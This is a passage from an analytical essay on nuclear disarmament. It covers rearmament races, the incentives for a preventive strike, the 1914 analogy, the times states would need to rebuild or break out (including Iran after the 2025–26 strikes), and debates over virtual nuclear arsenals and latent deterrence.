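How soon B notices also matters. With three interchangeable sites, B is safe if it starts after 10 days and almost certainly beaten if it starts after 60. Isegoria reproduces a passage in which Schelling says a state can protect its retaliatory forces either by preventing surprise or by ensuring that they survive it. A state can protect its ability to rebuild in the same two ways, except that early warning is little help if its programme is a chain. Sagan wants a disarmament treaty to ensure that no state could start rearming without others seeing it. In the example, that would protect B if it had three interchangeable sites, but not if it relied on one vital store.

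The layout of the sites also affects when A would strike. Against a chain, A's first weapon has an 80 percent chance of success on day 90. Against three substitutes, A cannot succeed before day 104, when it has three weapons and a 51 percent chance, and its odds improve if it waits until day 118. Those extra weeks could help anyone trying to stop the war.

Missile defences could lengthen A's lead. Glaser points out that better defences in effect improve a state's ability to rearm, because its rival must build more weapons to do the same damage. If A could shoot down B's first three missiles, B would not have a usable threat until it built its fourth weapon, on day 141. By then A would have eight weapons and a 94 percent chance of destroying three interchangeable sites.

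The state that is behind might also strike first. B knows by day 30 that A is rebuilding, and A will have no nuclear weapon for another 60 days. If A's own programme depends on a chain of facilities, B could try to break that chain with conventional bombing. A would expect this and might attack B's airfields first.

### When striking beats waiting

A good chance of success isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile. A leader also has to think that waiting is worse. Let *p* be the chance that A's strike stops B from rebuilding, and *q* the chance that B will attack A with nuclear weapons if A leaves it alone. Let *c* be the cost to A of having used nuclear weapons at all, as a fraction of what A would lose in a nuclear attack. Assume that B will certainly retaliate if the strike fails. Striking is then better for A when

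*q* > (1 − *p*) + *c*.

A should strike only if the danger of leaving B alone is greater than the risk that the strike fails plus what A loses by striking. Suppose that loss, *c*, is 0.2. If B has three interchangeable sites, A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 46 percent likely to attack. The threshold drops to about 20 percent if B's sites form a chain. If B has twelve interchangeable sites, A should never strike, however likely it thinks an attack is.

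These thresholds are fairly high, and a cautious leader might want an even better chance of success. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz himself as saying that even a "low probability" of a nuclear power getting a highly destructive attack through is enough to deter its enemies. A 26 percent chance of leaving B able to finish a bomb and retaliate would easily meet that standard, which makes it harder to share his pessimism about states that have only the capacity to rebuild. But the formula leaves out the conventional war that may have started the race. If A is losing that war, waiting hurts it even if B never uses a nuclear weapon, so A might strike at a much lower value of *q*.

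Each side's fear can also increase the other's. On day 120, B has one nuclear weapon and A has five. B may think it must use its weapon before A destroys it. A knows this, so it has to raise its estimate of *q*. Kahn called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Kahn also wrote that a government well ahead after a disarmament treaty collapsed might decide to end the arms race for good by defeating its opponent. It might even regard this as "a great public service", because it would prevent a return to the balance of terror. Strategists call this preventive war. The government attacks because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later, even if it doesn't think the rival is about to attack.

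### The comparison with 1914

Critics of abolition often compare this race with the start of the First World War, as Schelling did. On this account, Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia's large, slow army was ready. When Russia mobilised, Germany thought it had to attack at once, and a crisis in the Balkans became a general war. Ford calls the German plan the classic illustration of a mobilisation race that leads to war.

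Many historians doubt that mobilisation caused the war in this way. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders wanted a major war, or at least knowingly risked one. Marc Trachtenberg, in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990), found little evidence that governments lost control of events, and argued that their leaders chose general mobilisation knowing it meant war. The order of events also doesn't fit the simple explanation well. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, two days before Russia ordered general mobilisation. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia both reinforced their armies near their common border, then stood down without fighting.

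Even so, the German plan made mobilisation more dangerous. Other armies could mobilise and wait behind their borders, but Germany's generals had combined mobilisation with an attack, and their plan called for troops to enter Belgium within days to capture the fortress city of Liège. Some German leaders also preferred to fight soon because they feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat by about 1917. That motive fits Kahn's idea of preventive war better than the idea that nobody could stop the mobilisation trains.

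So 1914 is better evidence that a closing window can tempt a government already willing to fight than that a race can drag reluctant governments into war. A nuclear race would probably be slower than the mobilisations of 1914, which would give diplomats more time. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, described the time and effort of mobilising as "built-in safety features" on the use of force. But the winner of a nuclear race would gain a larger advantage. Germany's head start in 1914 was a matter of weeks, and all the great powers had huge armies, whereas the winner of a nuclear race would briefly have the only nuclear weapons in the world.

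### Whether a race must end in an attack

Michael Mazarr, who developed the idea of virtual arsenals, thought it "highly unlikely" that states would adopt doctrines of launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. If he is right, governments in a race would avoid Germany's mistake of tying mobilisation to attack. Ford replies that a doctrine written in peacetime is a weak safeguard, because the winner of the race may have a powerful incentive to strike unless the loser's ability to rebuild is invulnerable. He adds that people who want to take existing weapons off high alert can hardly rely on official policy here, since they argue that governments under enough pressure would launch on warning of an attack even if their official policy was to wait.

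Ford is right that doctrine alone would not hold back a government that expected to win by striking. But the incentive he describes depends on how vulnerable the loser is. In the worked example, the incentive almost vanishes with twelve interchangeable sites, and a doctrine of restraint would then be easy to keep. Mazarr called differences in how fast states could rebuild perhaps the hardest challenge for virtual arsenals, because a faster state might gain a strategic advantage.

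Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to take nuclear weapons off alert, offered another reply. He expected states to raise their readiness gradually in a crisis. The first weapons to return to alert, together with inactive ones that an enemy could not destroy, would act as "ballast" and steady the rest of the race. Ford calls this an astonishing concession. He asks why anyone should take weapons off alert or abolish them if having them on alert makes a crisis safer.

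Blair could answer that keeping weapons off alert in ordinary years might prevent accidents, even if having a few ready would be useful in a rare crisis. A government could reasonably accept some extra danger in the crisis in exchange for many safer years. But this does not help with the most dangerous part of a race from zero, when one side has its first weapons and the other has none. Blair relies on inactive weapons to keep a crisis stable, so they must already exist. He also assumes that they are invulnerable, which is the point in dispute.

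Blair also pointed out that the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. He took this as a sign that such steps need not provoke an enemy. That was reassuring when the United States had thousands of weapons and lost nothing by failing to notice, but in a race from zero, the same failure would give the other side a head start.

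## How quickly states could rebuild, and what latent programmes have provoked

Estimates of how long a disarmed state would need to make a nuclear weapon range from a few days to several years, depending mostly on what the state has kept. Under Mazarr's version of virtual arsenals, as Ford describes it, states would store warheads, missiles and fissile material separately and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Two RAND analysts suggested in 1993 that the major powers should be able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. These are targets for states that deliberately keep the parts, factories and staff, and no former nuclear power has tested them. Most historical cases involve states that started with much less.

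### Building from scratch, and giving up

The US Army took charge of the American bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a device in July 1945, a little under three years later. The project began with no plants for making fissile material and no certainty that a bomb would work, but it had enormous funds and about 125,000 workers at its peak. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, with considerable help from spies. Britain took nearly six years, from a secret decision by a few ministers in January 1947 to a test in October 1952.

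Britain's first bomb programme is the closest case to rebuilding, because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They already knew that a bomb worked and broadly how, but they had to wait for reactors and a plutonium plant. A former nuclear power could skip that wait if it still had plutonium in storage, but would face it again if a treaty had eliminated the material as well as the weapons.

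South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It took about five years to produce its first, in 1979, and had six by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed soon after taking office, and by the middle of 1991 technicians had taken all six apart and destroyed the drawings. The Cold War had ended and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the country had lost its main reasons for having the bomb. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in 1993. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium, so in principle it could skip the slowest stage of rebuilding. But the weapons programme employed only a few hundred people, most of whom must have retired or died by now. Nobody can say how long rebuilding would take, because no South African government has wanted to try.

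Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon vary widely. Joe Biden, then the American vice-president, said in 2016 that it could do so "virtually overnight". In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported an internal government study that estimated a prototype warhead would take three to five years. Japan has tonnes of plutonium but no team that has ever designed a weapon, so the timing depends on how long the design and engineering would take. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls the common claim that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from a bomb a bit of an exaggeration.

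Sagan (2010) argues in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that journalists, diplomats and scholars have misread IAEA reports and so have exaggerated how many states could build nuclear weapons in a short time. Estimates that forty or fifty countries are "capable" of building the bomb are therefore a poor guide to how many could join a race lasting a few months.

### What the United States has found hard to restart

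The United States has built roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads, yet it has struggled to start making their plutonium cores, called pits, again. A plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado could make more than a thousand pits a year until it stopped production in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons plants, now wants to make 80 a year, with 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

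The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly criticised this effort. Its main complaint is the title of its 2023 report, *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate*. In April 2026 NNSA still had no estimate of the full cost that met GAO standards. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that NNSA has also not produced the master schedule for plutonium work that GAO asked for in 2020.

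The NNSA announced the Savannah River plant in 2018. It now expects to finish the plant in September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion, according to a February 2026 GAO report cited in the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Los Alamos has had trouble obtaining gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive parts. The law required 10 plutonium pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, but a spokesman would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether the agency had met the requirement. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" making pits (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). The goal is still 80 a year by 2030, and Los Alamos would have to make nearly all of them because the Savannah River plant will not be ready.

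The agency also lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which goes into the W76 warhead for submarine missiles. Its makers had last produced it in the 1980s. When the agency needed more, it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. GAO reported in 2009 that the episode had cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warhead by at least a year. Engineers at Los Alamos later concluded that the original makers had not fully understood why their process worked.

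These delays are a poor guide to how fast the United States could rebuild in an emergency. The seventeen years for the Savannah River plant reflect peacetime safety rules and annual budgets, with thousands of finished warheads still in service. The Manhattan Project built its plants in a small fraction of that time. More importantly, if a treaty left the roughly 20,000 old American pits in storage, the country could reuse some of them and would not need a new pit plant at first. If the treaty required their destruction, pit production would become a bottleneck, and the American experience suggests the delay could be long.

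### Whether decades of decay would help

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and never fully write down. If design work stopped for a generation, they thought, later engineers would have to reinvent much of the bomb rather than copy it. Fogbank is a small example. The weapons laboratories seem to worry about losing this knowledge too. GAO notes that many of their research facilities are decades old, and that a 2022 review called for a plan to revitalise the buildings and the workforce.

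If states' ability to rebuild decayed, a race to rearm would be slower, but it might not be safer. Suppose two states each need about 100 days to rebuild, and one is 10 percent faster, so it finishes ten days ahead. If thirty years of neglect stretched the job to about 1,000 days, the same 10 percent would give it a lead of 100 days. Other governments would have much longer to notice and step in, but if they failed to, the winner would also have much longer to exploit its monopoly.

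Countries would also lose skills at different rates. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry would still have people who handle uranium and plutonium every day, while one that had closed its reactors would not. A government worried about falling behind could also keep a weapons team in training. Several decades after abolition, there would be good reason to doubt that former nuclear powers could rebuild within days or weeks, unless they had worked at staying ready. But the loss of skills gives little reason to think that they could not rebuild at all, or that they would all finish at the same time.

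### Iran's breakout time

Intelligence agencies and independent analysts have watched Iran's latency more closely than any other country's. In discussions of Iran, breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning that uranium into a weapon takes longer, so two estimates can look contradictory when only one of them includes that step. The table gives American estimates.

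| Period | Enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb | A finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | – |
| While the agreement was in force | about 12 months | – |
| Just before the strikes of June 2025 | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 months |
| After those strikes | – | 9–12 months |
| May 2026, after a second round of attacks | – | 9–12 months |

The US estimates for a finished weapon come from unnamed sources in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was more pessimistic. Before the 2025 strikes, it thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The estimates differ partly because the American ones were for a weapon that Iran could deliver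 to a target.

The 2015 agreement capped Iran's enriched uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The breakout time then fell from a year to a week or two, mainly because Iran had more and better centrifuges and a growing stock of uranium enriched most of the way to weapon grade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimates that Iran would have needed about five and a half months to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only about a month and a half from uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Limits on material and machines can therefore lengthen the breakout time considerably even when a country keeps its scientists, but that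 gain is lost within a few years if the limits end.

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). If all 440.9 kg was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

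The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that summer of the agency's standard, which is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Nearly eighteen months have passed without a check. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but they have not returned to the bombed sites. They cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. They have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

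Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### What the attacks achieved

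Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Supporters of the raid say it kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme until the raid. Saddam then ordered a secret programme on a larger scale. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort before Iraq had built a bomb. The raid removed the reactor but seems to have made Iraq try harder to get a bomb by other means, though nobody can know what it would have done with a working reactor.

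Syria's case better supports those who favour striking early. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild before civil war broke out in 2011.

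Neither country was latent in the strict sense, since neither could yet produce fissile material in useful amounts. Israel attacked while each programme still depended heavily on a single building. After abolition, a former nuclear power would have experienced staff, several sites and perhaps tonnes of material, so a single raid would be much less likely to stop it from rearming.

Iran was well past that stage in 2025. Israel bombed its nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. They also knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Yet by the American estimates, the strikes added only about six months to the time Iran would need for a bomb.

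The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and a truce followed on 7 April. They damaged the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged the plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. The American estimate did not change. Most of the American strikes were against conventional forces, and few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that Iran still had all of its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. Iran had told the IAEA as the first strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* says Iran promised to explain these measures later.

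Israel also killed leading Iranian scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks these deaths have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Know-how certainly can be destroyed", he said, even though knowledge cannot. If he is right, the official estimates may be too short. They would also be a poor guide to a first weapon's reliability, which matters to a leader thinking of using it.

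Iran therefore gives mixed evidence for Schelling's argument. Two governments attacked a latent state twice within nine months, although it had not built a weapon. But even with excellent intelligence and control of the air, they could not be confident of destroying the uranium. In the worked example of a race, an attack is worthwhile only if it is likely to stop the other side from finishing. An attacker that expected to delay its rival by six months and lose track of the uranium would have less reason to strike, unless six months was long enough to win a war.

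### Whether latency deters or provokes

Some governments have hoped that being able to build a bomb quickly would protect them. Fuhrmann quotes the former Iranian president Rafsanjani as saying that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbours would see that "to attack Iran would be foolhardy". Officials in Brazil, Japan and Spain also thought that their nuclear programmes gave them some influence or protection. Iran's experience shows that this belief can be wrong, but one case cannot show whether such programmes generally protect states.

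Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that other states were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. Two years later, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used a different design and found no significant effect. In their data, latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, they conclude that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that latency was more likely to harm Iran's security than to help it, which fits what happened in 2025 and 2026.

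Fuhrmann's later work suggests why the studies disagree. Fuhrmann and colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel). One test uses the United Nations votes of pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 to measure how closely their foreign policies agree. It compares how the votes changed after one rival became latent with how they changed in similar pairs where neither did.

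The result depended on whether the latent state seemed to be racing to build a weapon or showing restraint. The two countries' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least six years if it showed restraint, and 10 to 32 percent less similar if it raced. Restrained latent states also faced fewer international crises. Those that raced faced a significant risk of preventive attack, and their rivals tended to join an arms race. An average over both groups could easily show no effect.

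Diverging UN votes are far less serious than war, however, and the comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect. A government may race for the bomb because relations with its rival are already worsening, in which case their votes would have diverged anyway. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) found that states acquire latency mainly for security reasons, such as rivalries and alliances, rather than to meet energy needs. If threatened states are the ones that seek latency, later attacks on them may be due less to latency than to the threats they already faced.

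If Fuhrmann is right, former nuclear powers in a world without nuclear weapons could keep their reactors and stored material for years without alarming anyone much. But in a crisis they could quickly start to look like the unrestrained group, which would make attacks and arms races more likely. This supports Schelling's worry about crises, but it also suggests that visible restraint beforehand would be very valuable.

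*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) finds a "sweet spot" of nuclear capacity for states that try to win concessions from Washington by threatening to build the bomb. The threat is hard to believe if a state has too little capacity, but if it has too much, the other side is likely to doubt its promise to stop and may prefer to use force. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) adds that some states did win concessions from superpowers this way, but many others failed. Former nuclear powers would start far beyond the sweet spot, so they might struggle to convince each other that they had really stopped.

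### Attackers that already had the bomb

Israel and the United States carried out all of these strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran, and both had nuclear weapons while their targets had none. This makes the strikes a doubtful guide to a world without nuclear weapons. An attacker with a nuclear arsenal has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be bolder than a disarmed state would be. But the first state to build a bomb after abolition would have the only nuclear weapons in the world, which Iran would not have had, so its rivals would have a stronger motive to stop it.

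The peaceful cases have a similar problem. Japan and Germany have been latent for decades without being attacked, but American nuclear weapons protect both. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the same 2024 book, Fuhrmann accepts that it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to test with data how latency would work if nobody had assembled weapons.

The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s comes somewhat closer, since neither country had nuclear weapons. Iranian jets hit Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and did little damage. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr several times from 1984 onwards. The two states attacked each other's nuclear sites during a large conventional war, the setting Schelling feared most. But both were years away from a weapon, so neither had to decide what to do about a rival that might finish one within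 a week.

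## Whether the capacity to rebuild could deter by itself

A state that breaks out of a nuclear ban hopes to be the only one with nuclear weapons, at least for a while. It would have much less reason to try if it expected its rivals to rebuild before it could use that advantage. This is the reasoning behind a virtual arsenal, a capacity to rebuild that a state keeps in order to deter others from breaking out. Schelling feared a race to rebuild, but supporters of virtual arsenals hope that no state would start one if none expected to come out ahead.

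### From seizable plants to stored parts

The oldest version of this idea is in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers wrote within eight months of Hiroshima. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material. But the plants had to be on some country's territory, and the Authority could not defend them against that country's army, since any guard could be "little more than a token". The plan therefore relied on spreading the plants among the powers, so that a government would gain little by seizing the plants on its territory, because the others could seize theirs.

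The plants would be distributed among countries according to military balance, even though some countries needed the plants' electricity more than others. Because the Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small, a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the seizure would be an unmistakable warning.

The plan was weakest in the period before this balance existed. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would still have such plants throughout the transition and would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. That was reassuring in Washington, but the Soviet Union had no such plants and was already working on its own bomb. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal developed from the report, failed at the United Nations.

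Jonathan Schell returned to the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, so he dropped international ownership and left the factories with the nations. A treaty would let them make "considerable preparations" for building weapons and define how ready they could be. Ford quotes Schell's summary that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". In another passage, which Fuhrmann quotes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Schell compares statesmen in a world without nuclear weapons to chess players who call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Schell had no answer to the harder problem of getting the superpowers to agree.

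Two proposals from the 1990s would have kept more. A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force described a "virtual abolition" in which the major powers kept a few nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands, along with the industry to build many more, so it was not strictly zero. In a collection he edited in 1997, Michael Mazarr described a scheme for storing the parts of an arsenal separately. This may not be zero either, because a stored warhead is still a nuclear weapon unless it is also disassembled.

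| Proposal | What states would keep | How soon it would yield weapons | Who would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | Plants and small stocks of material, under international ownership | A year or more, for enough to affect a war | The powers with plants on their soil |
| Schell, 1984 | Factories and preparations, within treaty limits | As soon as the treaty's limits allowed | The former nuclear powers |
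| RAND, 1993 | A few weapons, and the industry to make many more | Hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months | The United States and other major powers |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Warheads, missiles and fissile material, stored apart | A few dozen within days or weeks | The existing nuclear powers |

The time needed to rearm falls from a year or more in 1946 to days or weeks in 1997. A shorter wait makes it harder for an attacker to win a war before its victim can rearm. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a capacity to build bombs within a year would not have saved Poland. But a shorter wait also reduces the warning other states get when one breaks out, and the 1946 plan depended on that warning.

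In 2010 the physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz presented a version of deterrence through the capacity to rebuild, for a world with no nuclear weapons at all. Former nuclear powers would protect that capacity in deep tunnels, and countries without it could ally with those that had it. Drell and Jeanloz wrote that it was not yet clear whether a world without nuclear weapons could be strategically stable.

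American governments already use a limited form of the idea. After the Cold War they kept spare warheads in case relations with other powers soured, a policy the Clinton administration called "lead and hedge". The Bush and Obama administrations then argued that working factories could replace some of the spares. Christopher Ford, who made this case in public for the Bush administration in 2007, still thinks a rebuilding capacity is most promising as a way to help states accept further cuts. But in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) admits he has become less optimistic about relying on it once no weapons remain. Slow factories, which America's have turned out to be, pose little risk to a country with thousands of finished weapons, but a country with none would depend on them entirely.

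### Capacity kept on purpose

Some states could build nuclear weapons after abolition even if no one had planned for it. Ford uses "Tier One" for a capacity that a state maintains deliberately and "Tier Two" for one that comes with a civil nuclear industry. A former nuclear power that stored weapon parts and kept a trained team would be in Tier One. Japan, which has reactors and plutonium but no weapons team, is in Tier Two.

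Japan's capacity to build nuclear weapons already brings it some influence. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance. Japan's foreign minister then said that his government was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons, because it could rely on the United States. Ford takes this as a case of a country benefiting now from weapons it might build later. But the benefit came from an anxious ally, and the episode does not show that North Korea became more cautious.

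A treaty could forbid deliberate preparations to rebuild (Tier One), but it could hardly forbid the capacity that comes with civil nuclear industry (Tier Two) without closing much of that industry worldwide. If it banned only deliberate preparations, the countries with the largest civil industries would be best placed to rebuild, and former nuclear powers might fall behind countries that had never had the bomb. Ford suggests that keeping some deliberate capacity may therefore be the "least worst" option for the former nuclear powers. The best argument for virtual arsenals is probably that, if states will be able to rebuild anyway, it may be safer for them to agree openly on what each one keeps than to leave everyone guessing.

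### Whether a factory can deter

Kenneth Waltz thought the capacity to rebuild could not deter by itself. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, a chapter of Mazarr's collection, Waltz (1997) answered Schell's slogan: "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence."

Matthew Fuhrmann's work suggests this claim is too strong. An aggressor might hold back because its victim could build a bomb during the war and then use it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by delayed attack. Governments treat nuclear weapons as a last resort, so a victim may have time to build one. In Vietnam, about four years passed between the arrival of the first American combat troops and President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969.

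Delay still weakens the threat. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that leaders everywhere would be wise enough to think so far ahead. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* adds that an aggressor might expect to win, or to destroy the factories, before the bomb was ready. People also tend to give less weight to later penalties, which is why criminologists have long thought that prompt punishment deters better.

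Iraq's war over Kuwait was a partial test of whether the capacity to build a bomb can deter an attack. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme in August 1990, hoping to have a bomb by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked in January anyway and had freed Kuwait by the end of February, before the bomb was due. The test is only partial because the United States had its own nuclear weapons.

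A factory therefore deters an aggressor only if the aggressor expects the weapons to be ready in time. This is a serious weakness against a quick land grab of the kind Waltz described, but it matters less for deterring breakout, because a state that breaks out has to build its weapons too. If every state needs 60 days and the others start ten days after the violator, the violator is the only nuclear power for ten days. If it had secretly kept finished weapons, though, it would be the only nuclear power for the full 60 days, and its rivals' factories would deter it much less.

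Deterrence also requires a believable promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, lists this as a condition for success, along with high stakes and the means to make fissile material. He names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to meet these conditions. All three are in Ford's Tier Two, and few people suspect any of them of planning a bomb. A former nuclear power with stored parts and a practised weapons team could make a much stronger threat, but it would have more trouble making its promise believable.

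### Allies and imitators

Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO now rely partly on American nuclear weapons for their protection. Waltz thought that the mere ability to build weapons was a "shaky" way to deter attacks on one's own country and would "find no credit abroad". American officials worried about the credibility of their promises to allies even when the United States had many thousands of warheads. Drell and Jeanloz, by contrast, called an alliance with a former nuclear power that could rebuild its weapons "plausible and effective".

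Their answer is reasonable for a distant ally with good defences. The ally's enemies would have no nuclear weapons at first either, and its protector could still send conventional forces. The answer is less convincing for a small country beside a much stronger one. An invader could occupy the country within days, and the protector would then have to decide whether to spend weeks rebuilding nuclear weapons, with its own factories under threat, to recover its ally's land. Such countries would have good reason to develop a rebuilding capacity of their own.

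Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, feared that the capacity to rebuild could spread like "wildfire". Each country that acquired it would give others a reason to prepare, and one country's decision to rebuild could set off all the rest. Five states with rebuilding programmes make ten pairs of possible rivals, and forty make 780. Schell had expected the balance in a world without nuclear weapons to be simpler than the Cold War's. That might be true with a handful of prepared states, but it is hard to believe with dozens.

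Supporters could reply that fear of a chain reaction should deter the first state from starting, but it could also deter the state that is supposed to respond. Peter Wilson, an analyst who had worked on the RAND study, wondered which American president would restart weapons production if doing so might lead many other countries to build the bomb. A small country planning to make five weapons might well conclude that no president would take that risk over so few.

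Against a small country, others could use conventional forces instead. The RAND analysts thought such an attack might be possible against a country like North Korea but could not see it working against China or Russia. Schell's later writing is inconsistent. In his 2010 essay for The Nation, he held that the world's conventional forces "would surely suffice" against a cheat, but in *The Power of Abolition* he had argued that if Russia were the cheat, only a return to nuclear arms could stop it. The second view seems right, so virtual arsenals would matter mainly among the great powers.

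That might be a reason to let only a few countries keep them. Wilson suggested the five permanent members of the Security Council, perhaps after enlarging it. The expense of protecting a rebuilding programme from attack might also keep the number down. But India has nuclear weapons and no permanent seat, and Schell agreed with Perkovich and Acton that India would be unlikely to accept the old double standard in a new form. If an agreement admitted India, Pakistan would then demand the same.

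### The people who would keep the arsenal

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who want abolition. *The Abolition* (McFarlane 1984), a peace-movement review with the same title as Schell's book, objected that the plan continued the policy of deterrence. Harald Müller has since taken this objection further. Ford quotes his warning that virtual arsenals would "reinforce the mentality that nuclear war is possible at any time" and would preserve a class of "arsenal-keepers" whose jobs would give them an interest in preventing complete abolition. Müller would accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage at most.

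In *The Importance of Framework Conditions*, a chapter in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Müller prefers a route to abolition in which the nuclear powers first cap their arsenals and become more open about them. They would then cut to very small numbers, possibly around a hundred weapons, and replace elaborate plans for nuclear war with a much simpler reliance on the weapons' existence. The habit of planning for nuclear war would already be fading by the time the last weapons were gone, and a permanent rebuilding programme would bring it back.

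Ford has the opposite worry, that the people maintaining the capacity to rebuild would be too weak. Governments could easily cut a costly programme that prepared for something everyone had agreed not to do, as the troubles of the American weapons plants suggest. Ford and Müller could each be right about different countries. Democracies might let their programmes decay while a dictatorship maintained its own, which would give the dictatorship a large lead in any race to rebuild.

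Banning the keepers would not solve this problem. Inspectors would still need people who could recognise a weapons programme, and Schelling and Bollfrass both expected every responsible government to have a plan for rearming. Some of the work would probably continue in secret. A better way to meet Müller's objection would be to reduce the virtual arsenal too. Schell wrote of steps "below zero" after the last weapon had gone. A treaty might, for example, let states keep enough to rebuild within weeks at first, then lengthen the time to months and later to years. Each step would reduce the keepers' work, though it would need the same kind of trust as the earlier cuts in weapons.

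### States that fear armies

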